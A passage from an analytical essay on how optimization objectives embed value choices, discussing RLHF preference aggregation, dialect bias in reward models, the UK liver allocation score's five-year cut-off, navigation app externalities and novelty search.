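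The researchers tested distributionally robust optimization (DRO) on a keyboard that suggests the next word. The training data were 366,361 tweets, which an earlier study had sorted by estimated demographic group into African American English and standard American English. The researchers made five different mixtures of the two kinds of tweet and trained two versions of the keyboard on each, one with ordinary training and one with DRO. A thousand online workers each copied out ten tweets with one of the ten versions, then said how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using it. The researchers used the answers to simulate changes over time. For African American English, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of users who would stay from 0.7 to 0.85, while the figures for standard English fell only slightly. However, the workers were copying assigned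 tweets and did not necessarily speak the dialect.

When the groups are known, training can also raise accuracy in the worst group while lowering the average only slightly. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a network to tell blond hair from dark on 162,770 photographs of celebrities, only 1,387 of which showed blond men. With ordinary training, the network was right on 94.8 percent of new photographs but on only 41.1 percent of those in its worst group. Minimizing the worst group's loss made no difference at first, because the network had learned the training photographs almost perfectly and there was hardly any loss left to reduce in any group. When they also stopped training early, accuracy in the worst group rose to 88.3 percent, and average accuracy fell to 91.8 percent.

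The majority loses far more in the speech example because the two groups want opposite things. In the photographs, a network that learns to use the hair can be accurate for everyone, and the errors come from a shortcut that works for most people.

Without group labels, DRO cannot easily distinguish high loss in a neglected group from high loss caused by corrupted data or by someone deliberately feeding in bad examples. Hashimoto and colleagues consider their version of DRO unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions, because the examples it protects may not match the groups that have suffered discrimination.

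Champion (2025), in *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*, objects that minimizing the worst group's loss can also cause unnecessary harm. Only the worst group's loss affects the score, so the method does not guarantee a Pareto optimal result, meaning one in which no group can do better without another doing worse. If the worst group's loss cannot go below 0.25, the score is the same whether everyone else has a loss of 0.10 or 0.25. A designer could fix this by using the average loss to break ties.

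### Pooling human preferences

Developers of chatbots face the same choice when they combine the opinions of many raters. The raters compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual reward model gives each answer a a single score u(a), and predicts that a rater will prefer a to b with probability

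e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

A model that gives each option one score for all raters can't represent one kind of rater preferring a and another preferring b. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the ratings but is missing from the model's input, which can include a rater's income, culture or reading of the instructions.

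They prove that, with enough data and evenly sampled pairs, the reward model ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a voting rule. If p(a, b) is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer a to b, and there are n answers, the Borda count of a is

BC(a) = (1/n) Σ p(a, b)

summed over the answers b. Roughly, fitting the model makes its predicted number of wins for each answer match the actual number, so the answers that win more often get higher scores.

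In the speech example, suppose raters compare settings spread evenly between 0 and 1. A majority rater prefers a setting θ to a fraction 1 − θ of the other settings, and a minority rater prefers it to a fraction θ. Weighting the two groups by size gives a Borda count of 0.9(1 − θ) + 0.1θ, which is highest at θ = 0. The minority has no effect on which setting the reward model ranks highest, just as it had none when we used the average absolute distance.

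Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US government aid for poorer students. Suppose mentioning the grants lowers utility by one unit for each of the richer 80 percent and raises it by twenty units for each of the poorer 20 percent. Mentioning them then raises average utility by 3.2 units, but students prefer answers without them in 80 percent of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave them out.

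More ratings would not help, because comparisons record which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. If the poorer students gained only two units each, no comparison would change, but the average would be −0.4 and leaving the grants out would be right. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The standard method does recover it when the disagreement is only random noise that affects all answers alike.

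A Borda count can pick a different answer from the one most raters prefer. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. Most raters prefer A to B, but B has the higher Borda count because everyone prefers it to C. The majority could make A win by pretending to rank B last. Voting theorists have long known about this incentive to misreport, and raters who want to influence a chatbot have it too.

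### Protecting the minority of raters

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a single reward model predicts a minority's preferences as the minority shrinks. The experiment used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, the reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70.4 percent accuracy. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, this fell to 42 percent, which is worse than chance. Accuracy for the first group rose from 66.8 to 71.6 percent.

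One alternative to a single reward model sorts raters into clusters by their choices, trains a reward model for each cluster, and at each step trains the chatbot to please whichever cluster is currently least satisfied. In a test with two groups of simulated raters, the resulting chatbot beat the original model in 57.5 percent of comparisons by the majority's standards and 60 percent by the minority's. A chatbot trained on a single reward model, built from a ten-to-one mixture of the two groups' preferences, did so in 55.1 and 45.1 percent. The majority apparently lost nothing, but the test used only 50 questions.

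*MPO* (2025) notes that this approach takes a lot of compute because it needs several reward models, and that balancing competing objectives can make training unstable. The method also has to compare scores between groups to find the worst-off one, but scores learned from comparisons have no common unit. A group whose members choose more consistently will tend to get more extreme scores, whether or not they care more.

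A less ambitious option is to detect the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of possible scores for each answer. Some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but the training data didn't label which was which. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1 percent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving one. Ranking answers by the low end of their range reduced this to 13.4 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 percent. This method penalizes answers that divide raters, which is useful for dangerous requests. But the Pell Grant advice also divides raters, so it could be penalized too.

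### Dialect in reward models

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models for bias against African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used a rule-based program to translate all the text from what they call White Mainstream English into African American Language. After translation, the models' accuracy at picking the better answer fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models.

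In one case, the prompt was a request for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. The reward model gave the higher score to a refusal in the mainstream version, but after translation it gave the higher score to an answer that supplied a PIN.

All 17 models also gave higher scores to answers in mainstream English than to their translations into African American Language, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. This held even when the prompt was in African American Language, so training on these scores would steer a chatbot away from the user's dialect. Some users may not mind, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

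The translation program may account for some of the difference. Speakers rated its output accurate in meaning but only moderately natural (about 3 out of 5), and a reward model may simply give odd sentences lower scores. When the researchers used 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the African American Language version higher and two showed no clear difference. These texts were mostly tweets without prompts, which reward models don't normally score, so neither test is conclusive.

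Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten reward models on reasoning problems, with each question written in standard English and in African American English and the answer kept the same. Eight of the ten gave significantly different scores for the two dialects, though a fair reward model should have shown no difference. The effects were small, and their direction depended on the task. On average, the models favoured standard English in algorithm problems and African American English in logic and planning. Because the answers stayed the same, the study does not test whether reward models still prefer answers in mainstream English.

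Yang also found that language models themselves were about 3 percentage points less accurate on problems in the African American dialect. Random typing errors and translations into other languages lowered their accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Raters' preferences are therefore probably only part of the problem, and fixing how developers combine them would not remove it.

### Which aggregation is fair?

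Hashimoto and colleagues base their method on the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, under which a society should do as well as it can for its worst-off group. They acknowledge that their method inherits the objections to Rawls, including that the principle is extremely risk-averse. The speech example shows why this objection is serious. If only one user in a million preferred a setting of 1, minimizing the worst loss would still give a setting of 0.5, and everyone else would have a worse recognizer for that one person's sake.

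But a plain sum can neglect a small group, as the first row of the table shows. The economist John Harsanyi, one of Rawls's critics, defended sums in which extra benefits count for less the better off someone already is. The averages in the table differ in a similar way. Squaring the distances makes large losses count for more, which moves the setting from 0 to 0.1. Raising them to the fourth power moves it to about 0.32, and higher powers bring it ever closer to 0.5. The dispute over whether to use sums or give priority to the worst-off is therefore partly about how much more a large loss should count than a small one.

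Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, reject optimizing a single number because people hold different values that no one number can represent. They argue that a good doctor doesn't maximize a "health score", but tries to keep blood pressure, insulin and other measures within a normal range and decides which matters most for each patient. Kloumann and Tygert would rather have algorithms work within prohibitions, with people such as judges settling conflicts case by case.

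A less radical proposal is to keep the objectives separate and show decision-makers all the Pareto optimal models. *Optimizing fairness tradeoffs in machine learning with multiobjective meta-models* (2023) recommends this because nobody knows in advance how much making a model fairer will increase its overall error. Reducing the difference in error rates between groups to 1 percent might raise the overall error by 1 percent or by 50 percent.

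This is good advice, but someone still has to choose a model. In the speech example, every setting from 0 to 1 is Pareto optimal, so the list rules out none of them. Whichever setting they choose implies a weight for each group. For example, minimizing the average squared distance would give a setting of 0.3 if the minority made up 30 percent of users. Giving priority to the worst-off group leads to a setting of 0.5, which is also the best setting when both groups have equal weight. *MPO* derives a similar link for chatbots, where the max-min objective is a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with the weights that make the sum lowest.

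Every decision, including a judge's, aggregates somehow. Kloumann and Tygert concede a version of this, since one can always define a function that equals 1 for whatever happened and 0 for everything else. They reply that such a function is useless because nobody can write it down beforehand. I would argue only that the weights a decision implies do not show that anyone should fix them in advance and have a powerful optimizer maximize the result.

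The trade-off disappears if each group can have its own setting, which would reduce every loss in the speech example to zero. This requires information about what each user needs, and it works only for things people do not have to share.

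## Cut-offs in time, place and who is counted

The weights in an objective settle how much each person counts, but the sum also has to stop somewhere. Every objective covers some period, some territory and some list of people. If v(i, t) is the effect of a decision on person i at time t, a typical objective is

P = Σ v(i, t), for people i in a group G and times t up to T

An effect on someone outside G, or on anyone after T, adds nothing to P, however large it is. It is an unmentioned attribute, so an optimizer will sacrifice it if that frees resources for something that increases P. For example, a maintenance program that minimizes costs over five years will skip a $1,000 repair that would prevent $50,000 of damage in the sixth year.

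Some objectives have no fixed cut-off in time but give later outcomes less and less weight. In reinforcement learning, engineers usually multiply each reward by a discount factor once for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1 percent of the same reward now, so the distant future has almost no influence on the choice.

### How the UK ranks patients for a liver

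A donated liver usually goes to one patient, so a health service has to rank the people waiting. Until March 2018, the UK ranked them within territories. The local transplant centre got the first offer of each liver and gave it to its sickest suitable patient, without considering sicker patients at other centres. The National Liver Offering Scheme then created a single national ranking for livers from donors whose brains had stopped functioning. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the aims were to gain more years of life from the available livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list.

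The new scheme removed a cut-off in place but introduced one in time, at five years. It ranks most adults by their Transplant Benefit Score, which NHS Blood and Transplant defines as estimated five-year survival with the liver on offer minus estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. Statistical models produce two curves for each patient, showing the chance of being alive on each future day with and without the transplant. The area under each curve, up to five years, is the number of days the patient can expect to live within that period, and the score is the difference between the two areas. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, the calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor.

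Suppose a young patient would live for 3 years without a liver transplant and 30 with one, while an older patient would live for 1 year without one and 10 with one. The table shows how many years each would gain from the liver, counting only the years before the cut-off.

| Cut-off | Young patient's gain | Older patient's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 | 4 |
| 10 years | 7 | 9 |
| 12 years | 9 | 9 |
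| 20 years | 17 | 9 |
| None | 27 | 9 |

With a five-year cut-off, the older patient gets the liver, although the young patient would gain three times as many years. A ten-year cut-off would not change the order.

If both patients would outlive the cut-off with a transplant, each patient's score is the length of the period minus their survival without one, so the score ranks them only by how soon they would die untreated. The real scheme comes close to this, so its score mostly measures need, although it was designed to measure benefit. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Liver Transplantation* (2025) puts five-year survival after a first planned transplant at 83 percent for adults, so most recipients are still alive when the score stops counting. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, point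 out that expected survival with a transplant is therefore about 4.5 of the five years for most groups of patients.

### What the score does to younger patients

PSC Support is a charity for people with a liver disease that doctors often diagnose in young adults. The charity and six other patient groups responded jointly to an official review of the scheme. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) cites a 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues, who calculated scores from the ages and blood results of patients at Edinburgh's transplant unit, supplemented with synthetic data. Of 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the UK waiting list. The researchers compared patients aged 25 to 49 with those aged 60 or over. UKELD is the UK's standard measure of liver disease severity, and all the figures are medians.

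| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant, in days | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant, in days | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older and younger patients were equally ill by the standard measure, but the older patients' median score was almost twice as high. Some older patients could reach a score that would probably lead to an offer while their disease was still too mild for the waiting list (a UKELD below 49). To reach that score, many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which counts as highly urgent.

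The cut-off explains only part of this. It makes predicted survival with a transplant almost equal for younger and older patients, so the score doesn't count the decades younger patients stand to gain. But the gap in the scores comes from the predictions of survival *without* a transplant, which differ by 598 days. If older patients do die that much sooner at the same level of severity, their need is greater and the score correctly reflects it. Attia and colleagues doubt that the predictions are accurate, because follow-up was short and the waiting-list data may be biased. They also note that neither the United States nor Eurotransplant, which shares organs among several European countries, gives priority by age.

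Narayanan and colleagues quote a liver specialist, Palak Trivedi, as saying that patients under 45 cannot score high enough for priority, however ill they are. The modelling suggests that this is a little too strong, since some very ill younger patients could reach the necessary score. The waiting times do show a large change, though. According to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, patients aged 26 to 39 used to wait an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. By 2023 the gap had grown to 156 days. (It is the gap that roughly quadrupled, not the wait.)

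The score leaves out quality of life. In the patient groups' response, a woman describes itching so severe that she could hardly sleep or work. She was on a separate list for unusual conditions, but patients ranked by the score can have the same symptoms. Each day that such a patient is likely to survive on the list lowers their score, because the formula subtracts it as a day they would have had anyway.

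### The case for the scheme

The scheme has probably saved lives. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe how the scheme's designers simulated three rankings on patient records that were not used to fit the models. One ranking used only survival on the list, another only survival after a transplant, and the third the difference between them. The designers compared deaths on the list and total years of life under each ranking, and judged the difference best. In the first two years of the scheme, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, survival after joining the list improved, and survival after a transplant did not get worse.

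This comparison of periods before and after the change cannot separate the effect of the score from that of national liver sharing, which began on the same day. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the improvement came from national sharing, better measurement of need, or both. If so, the scheme would still be a success, but the improvement would not be evidence for the five-year benefit formula.

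Attia and colleagues acknowledge that death rates also became equal across age groups. This is the best answer to the complaint about waiting times. If older patients die sooner without a transplant, giving everyone the same wait would mean more deaths among them. Olive McGowan, chief nurse at NHS Blood and Transplant, told BBC News that the service must prevent deaths on the waiting list and transplant "those who are most in need". But ranking patients by need is a different goal from gaining the most years of life, and the service had announced both.

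A patient group had warned about the cut-off in 2015, three years before the scheme began. Narayanan and colleagues quote its objection that the formula did not account for how many more years a younger patient loses by dying. They add that the designers discuss the five-year limit in their 2024 paper without mentioning its effect on younger patients.

### What has changed since

The first major revision dealt with a different fault. The scheme used separate models for patients with and without cancer, and together these implied that a patient would survive longer on the list with cancer than without it. Patients with cancer therefore rarely received offers through the score in its first three years. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 it set the factor for being in hospital to zero in the non-cancer models, but it kept the five-year limit both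 times.

British Liver Trust (2024) reports that people with acute-on-chronic liver failure, in which long-term liver disease suddenly leads to organ failure, now have a separate route that gives them priority for transplants. These patients are often young adults, and 70 percent used to die within 28 days.

The official review proposed a larger redesign in 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS* describes draft recommendations that would base the score on need, add measures of quality of life and stop using age as an unadjusted variable. Patients could appeal, and a public tool would calculate their scores. In the *Medical Director Bulletin* for December 2025 and January 2026, Manas, the service's medical director for transplantation, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-wrote the study with Attia. Patients have reason to be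 cautious about the timetable, since PSC Support complains that some changes agreed earlier had still not happened after more than five years.

A score based on need would make the five-year limit on benefit irrelevant, because it would no longer measure benefit. Changing how the score uses age would probably help younger patients more, since the two age groups in the Edinburgh data had the same median severity. But the young patient in the worked example would still come second, because they have 3 years to live and the older patient has 1. The redesign drops the goal of maximizing years of life, which may well be the right choice, but it still does not count the years that the old formula missed.

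Meanwhile, livers from donors whose hearts had stopped have remained outside the national ranking, and each centre chooses which of its patients gets them. These made up 313 of the 874 livers transplanted from deceased donors in 2024/2025, or 36 percent. PSC Support calls them a lifeline for some of its members, because doctors can use them to help patients whom the score disadvantages. This local choice is left over from the territorial system that the national scheme partly replaced, and it now compensates for some of the scheme's faults.

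NHS Blood and Transplant has also changed an age cut-off for donor hearts. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that hearts from donors aged 16 or over used to go to adults ahead of children, who waited five times as long. In December 2026, after pressure from doctors and families, the service announced it would give children much higher priority for these hearts.

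### Stanford's vaccine formula

A formula can also leave people out without a rule that explicitly excludes them. In December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California used a formula to choose which staff would receive its first 5,000 doses of a COVID-19 vaccine. ProPublica reported that the list included only seven of the hospital's roughly 1,300 residents, who are doctors in training. Many residents were treating COVID-19 patients every day.

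A chief resident told colleagues that the formula had put residents at a disadvantage because they were young and had no assigned location to enter. MIT Technology Review published the details of the formula, which gave points for age and for how common infection was in an employee's job and department, but none for contact with infected patients. Residents move between departments, so a nurse who always worked on a COVID-19 ward could earn points for working there, while a resident spending the month on the same ward might not.

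Stanford apologized and promised to revise the plan. An eligibility check would not have revealed the problem, because the residents were on the staff and eligible for the vaccine. Counting the chosen staff by job would have revealed it before anyone received a dose.

### People who are affected but are not users

A company may never collect any data on the people its system affects. A navigation app, for example, looks for the fastest route for its drivers. If a residential street saves them a minute, the app sends them down it, whether ten people live there or a thousand. Even when residents use the app, it counts only their travel time, not the traffic outside their homes.

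In economics, an externality is an effect of a decision on people outside the group that makes it. Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018), in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions*, list several that are common in optimization systems, including disregard for non-users and experimenting on people who then bear the risks. Their main example is Waze, a navigation app. They cite a Los Angeles Times report of spinouts and crashes after apps directed drivers onto one of the city's steepest streets. Waze had no explicit way to receive feedback from non-users affected by its routes.

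Making the app fairer to its users would not help these residents, because the street would still be full of cars even if every driver got an equally good route. Tests may also miss the harm, because congestion depends on how many people follow the app's directions after its release.

Some residents responded by reporting false road closures and traffic jams to Waze. The app's objective included predicted travel time but not the residents' peace and safety, so they changed the predicted travel time. Overdorf and colleagues see such tactics as a model for what they call protective optimization technologies, tools that let people influence a system from outside when its operator will not help. One drawback is that the cars may move to the next street, where the objective also leaves out residents' peace and safety.

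*Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) distinguishes careless omissions from deliberate ones. Suppose a shirt company chooses its textile supplier by minimizing cost, and the cheapest factory has dangerous working conditions. The person who wrote the objective may not have known about the conditions or may have chosen to ignore them. The objective is the same in both cases, so only other evidence can show which it was.

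Overdorf and colleagues put more weight on deliberate omissions. They object that AI safety researchers usually treat harmful side effects as accidents of poor design, even though a company may profit from the objective as it stands. This is a fair criticism of much work on specification gaming, which tends to assume that the designer would fix the objective if they could. A designer who benefits from an omission needs an outside reason to correct it, such as a tax or a regulation.

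The form of the remedy matters too. A city could limit navigation apps to sending 100 cars an hour down any residential street. Laufer and colleagues point out that optimal solutions tend to "bump up against" such constraints, as when a developer builds exactly the required number of rent-stabilized flats. If every side street saved drivers time, an app would therefore send 100 cars an hour down each one, including streets that used to have ten. A penalty for each car would create an incentive to send fewer than 100.

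### When a cut-off is defensible

Nobody can add up every effect on everyone for ever, so some cut-off is unavoidable. The usual justification is that forecasts become unreliable. Narayanan and colleagues quote the liver scheme's designers as saying that they chose five years because the data were "readily available", while longer follow-up was not. The original model of survival after a transplant used operations from 2006 to 2012 and records extracted in 2014. Many of those patients had been followed for less than five years by then, so the choice was understandable at the time. It is harder to defend now, about 20 years after the earliest of those operations.

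The data on survival *without* a transplant were worse. Most patients receive a transplant, die or leave the list within two years, and NHS Blood and Transplant warned that the small number of deaths after that could make its estimates unreliable. When it updated the models, it filled the gap with a simulated curve based on published data and other registries. If that was acceptable for the third to fifth years on the list, a similar estimate would seem acceptable for survival beyond five years after a transplant. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* estimates benefit over patients' whole life expectancy. The average gain was between 5.4 and 6.6 years at every level of severity, more than the highest score possible under the UK formula.

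Uncertainty about the distant future is a reason to give it less weight, but a cut-off gives it no weight. If each year in the worked example counts for about 5 percent less than the one before, the young patient's gain is worth 12.8 years and the older patient's 6.9. The older patient comes first only if the discount is more than about 14 percent a year. The forecast also doesn't have to be precise. The young patient gains more as long as they live more than 12 years with the new liver, so the ranking is the same whether they live 20 years or 40.

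A cut-off does no harm if the options differ little beyond it. If all the patients on a list were about the same age and had similar prospects after a transplant, ranking them over five years would probably give much the same order as ranking them over a lifetime. The scheme's designers could have checked this assumption by comparing what happens to younger and older recipients after the fifth year.

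There is also a moral argument for limiting how many future years the score counts. Without a limit, the score would favour the young so strongly that many older patients might never receive a liver. It would also count against a young patient with a second illness that shortens life. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, told BBC News that any change in favour of one group would disadvantage another. A limit is one way to balance these claims, but then five years is a moral choice that needs a moral defence, which the availability of data does not provide.

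Cut-offs in place and membership are easier to justify when someone else is responsible for what lies outside them. The UK's liver scheme can reasonably rank only patients on the UK list if other countries run their own schemes. The navigation app's cut-off is harder to justify, because its drivers' routes cause the residents' problem. A city government represents those residents, and it can close a street or ban a turn, which the app then has to take into account. But this takes time, and the city first has to find out where the traffic is coming from.

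Effects that fall outside an objective's cut-off may also influence later decisions. Laufer and colleagues describe predictive policing software that used past crime records to recommend where to send officers, treating each decision as separate. Officers recorded more crime where they patrolled, and those records shaped the next recommendations, even though each decision's time horizon excluded the effect of patrols on later data.

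## Knowledge that an objective filters out

The policing software learned only from crimes that officers had recorded, so anything residents knew but nobody wrote down had no effect on where it sent patrols. An objective can leave out knowledge like this even when it takes everyone affected into account.

Sometimes the knowledge is available but unused, like the knee patients' reports of their pain, and a new label is enough to put it to use. But if the people who knew something are gone, or the thing they knew about no longer exists, changing the objective later will not recover the knowledge.

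### The German forests

The political scientist James Scott begins *Seeing Like a State* (1998) with scientific forestry, which German states developed in the late eighteenth century. Officials wanted revenue, so they measured a forest by the timber it could yield. Villagers also grazed animals in the forest and gathered fodder, fruit, kindling, resin and medicinal plants, but the officials' tables included none of this. Foresters calculated how much wood a standard tree would contain at each age, and over decades they replaced mixed old forest with rows of trees of a single species and age, mostly Norway spruce or Scotch pine. These were easy to count, cut and sell.

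The first generation of trees grew very well. The trouble became clear only after about a century, when later generations of spruce were yielding 20 to 30 percent less. In Scott's explanation, the first spruces had lived off soil that the old forest had built up, and the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth, dead wood and wildlife that renewed it. Later foresters put up nesting boxes for birds and brought in ant colonies to replace some of what was missing.

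The omitted attributes competed with the score in the content recommender, but in the forest they also produced it. They did so too slowly for anyone to see the connection in the yield tables, so even an official who cared only about timber would have wanted to know about the soil.

Scott uses the Greek word *metis* for practical knowledge of a particular place or craft, such as knowing which slope stays wet in spring. The blog post *high modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) quotes his case for "the indispensable role of practical knowledge, informal processes, and improvisation". Such knowledge is hard to put in a table because much of it is skill and much of it applies to only one place. It is also easy to destroy. For example, if villagers can no longer use a forest, their children have no reason to learn about it.

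Scott himself calls the forest example a parable, and a parable cannot show how often simple measures fail. His explanation of the worst state projects also has four conditions, and a society that officials can measure is only one of them. The others are an ideology that makes officials want to redesign that society, an authoritarian state willing to act, and a population too weak to resist.

The economist Brad DeLong complains that Scott does not credit the Austrian economists, who had reached similar conclusions. His complaint is partly about scholarly manners, but it also points to a gap in Scott's argument. Austrian economists such as Friedrich Hayek held that market prices carry scattered local knowledge to people who could never have collected it. A price is a single number with almost all its context removed, so if the Austrians were right, at least some simple numbers spread local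 knowledge as well as discarding it.

### Why numbers travel

*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) explains why large institutions prefer measures that leave so much out. It draws on the historian Theodore Porter, who argued that a written judgement is full of detail but hard to use without shared background. Turning the judgement into a number removes most of the detail, so a distant stranger can understand the number and add it to others.

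People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was the amount of land needed to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil. Suppose a family needs 30 acres in the valley and 120 on a hillside. If a king gives each soldier 30 acres, those on the hillside get only a quarter of the land they need, whereas one hide each would support them all. The hide is the better measure of what the soldiers need, but only someone who knows the local soil, weather and game can say how big a hide is. The acre replaced it because a distant office can administer acres without that knowledge.

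Replacing a bad metric with a better one can therefore solve only part of the problem. An institution needs numbers that mean the same thing everywhere, and a measure adjusted to each place would mean different things in different places. School grades have to be comparable too. A teacher can use written comments to tell a future nurse and a future lawyer quite different things about their essays, but an admissions office cannot sort thousands of applicants by comments.

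Nguyen is mainly concerned with what he calls value capture, which happens when people adopt such measures as their own goals. A person or group starts with values that are rich, subtle or still forming, then enters a setting that offers a simple version of them, and the simple version comes to dominate their decisions. In one of his examples, two friends of a relative, on a long-planned holiday in Europe, refused to go to the opera because it would not add enough steps to their Fitbits.

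People can use a simple measure without value capture. For example, someone might aim for a daily number of steps but still judge that target by the richer goal of health, checking after a few months whether they feel any healthier and dropping the target if they do not.

Nguyen's main evidence comes from two sociologists, Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied American law schools after a magazine began to rank them. Before the rankings, students chose a school by reading about schools' missions, visiting campuses and talking to people, which helped many work out what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, most tried to get into the highest-ranked school they could. Most schools with distinctive missions, such as serving poor communities nearby, gave them up to protect their rank. The schools may only have been responding to incentives, since a fall in the rankings cost them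 donations and applicants. The students are the better example of value capture, though some of them were also thinking about employers.

The students never learned what they wanted, because the ranking made it unnecessary to find out. This is a problem for any plan that relies on people to notice when a proxy has drifted from the true objective, because they can only notice if they have the true objective in mind.

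### The case for shared measures

Nguyen describes value capture as a trade-off, usually with obvious benefits and less obvious costs. He does not claim that it is always wrong. People often buy a step counter because they want the motivation, and it seems to get them walking.

Standard measures also let strangers check each other's claims. Surveyors who disagree about an acre can measure the field again, but villagers who disagree about a hide may have to trust a local expert, who may be related to one of them. A measure that needs local knowledge gives power to the people who have that knowledge, and they will not always use it fairly.

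The hospital cost study shows the benefit of standard records. Each doctor may have known that some patients were sicker than their risk scores suggested, but that knowledge stayed with individual doctors. Obermeyer and colleagues could show the pattern across almost 50,000 people because diagnoses and blood tests are recorded in a standard form. These measures revealed needs that the cost measure had hidden. It is probably better to keep several measures, along with the notes that do not fit any of them, than to abandon measurement.

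### Steps that lower the score

Even an objective that correctly identifies the best solution can discard knowledge during the search for it. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a simulated robot that has to reach a certain point in a maze. Small neural networks steer the robot. A program tests many networks, lets the high-scoring ones reproduce with random changes, and repeats this for up to 250,000 tests.

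The obvious score is

f = b − d

where d is the robot's distance from the goal at the end of its run and b is a constant that keeps the score positive. Reaching the goal gives the highest possible score, so nothing is wrong with how the objective ranks finished solutions. But the maze has dead ends close to the goal, and the real route first leads away from it. A robot that has learned the first part of the route scores worse than one stuck in a dead end, so its network is less likely to reproduce. Researchers call such an objective deceptive. The discarded networks are what Lehman and Stanley call stepping stones.

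Their alternative, novelty search, does not use the distance to the goal at all. It scores a robot by how far it finished from where other robots finished:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the robot's final position, μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest final positions among the current population and an archive of earlier discoveries, and dist is the squared distance between two positions. The first robot to reach a dead end gets a high score. Later ones get low scores because other robots have already finished there, and eventually robots can finish somewhere new only by learning to get around the walls. The program stops when a robot happens to reach the goal.

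| Maze | Scored by distance to goal | Scored by novelty | Selected at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tested |

In the hard maze, selecting networks for progress towards the goal worked no better than selecting them at random. In the medium maze, novelty search and the ordinary objective both always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 tests on average and the objective about 56,000. Lehman and Stanley also tried a harder task, teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Robots produced by novelty search walked 4.0 metres on average, compared with 2.9 metres for robots selected for distance.

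Novelty search also discards information, since it records where a robot finished but not how it got there. Lehman and Stanley tested how much this matters. In one experiment they divided the hard maze into a grid of only 16 squares and did not distinguish between robots that finished in the same square. The search took about three times as long but still found the goal. In another, they recorded only the robot's distance from the goal and rewarded unusual distances. This solved the maze in just 11 of 40 runs.

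The kind of information a measure leaves out can matter more than the amount. The coarse grid groups positions that are near each other, while distance from the goal can group positions on opposite sides of the maze, such as a dead end and a crucial point on the real route.

### When searching for novelty fails

The last row of the table shows the main weakness of novelty search. With two outer walls gone, a robot could wander into empty space and finish somewhere new every time without learning anything about the maze. The difference between 5 and 2 successes in 100 runs is small enough to be chance. Novelty search needs a world where the number of ways to behave is limited, or where the new ways are mostly interesting.

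Cuccu and Gomez tested novelty search on a task with a much larger space of possible solutions and found that selecting for novelty alone gave no advantage over ordinary selection. Novelty search does well in some harder mazes, though. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports that it solved a very hard maze in 85 of 100 runs, while a search guided by distance to the goal never did. In an even harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 48 runs, and a related method that rewards unexpected behaviour succeeded in 67.

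Novelty search also does not favor improvements to a solution once it has found one. *To know the objective is not (necessarily) to know the objective function* (2018), an editorial in a data-mining journal, argues more broadly that nothing in the method favors finding the best solution efficiently, or at all. The editorial suggests looking for a better objective function instead, such as one that combines the distance to the goal with the distance from the start and the number of collisions. Lehman and Stanley agree that novelty search is not simply better than using an objective. They suggest using it to find a rough solution and then refining that with an ordinary score, or rewarding both novelty and a high score at once.

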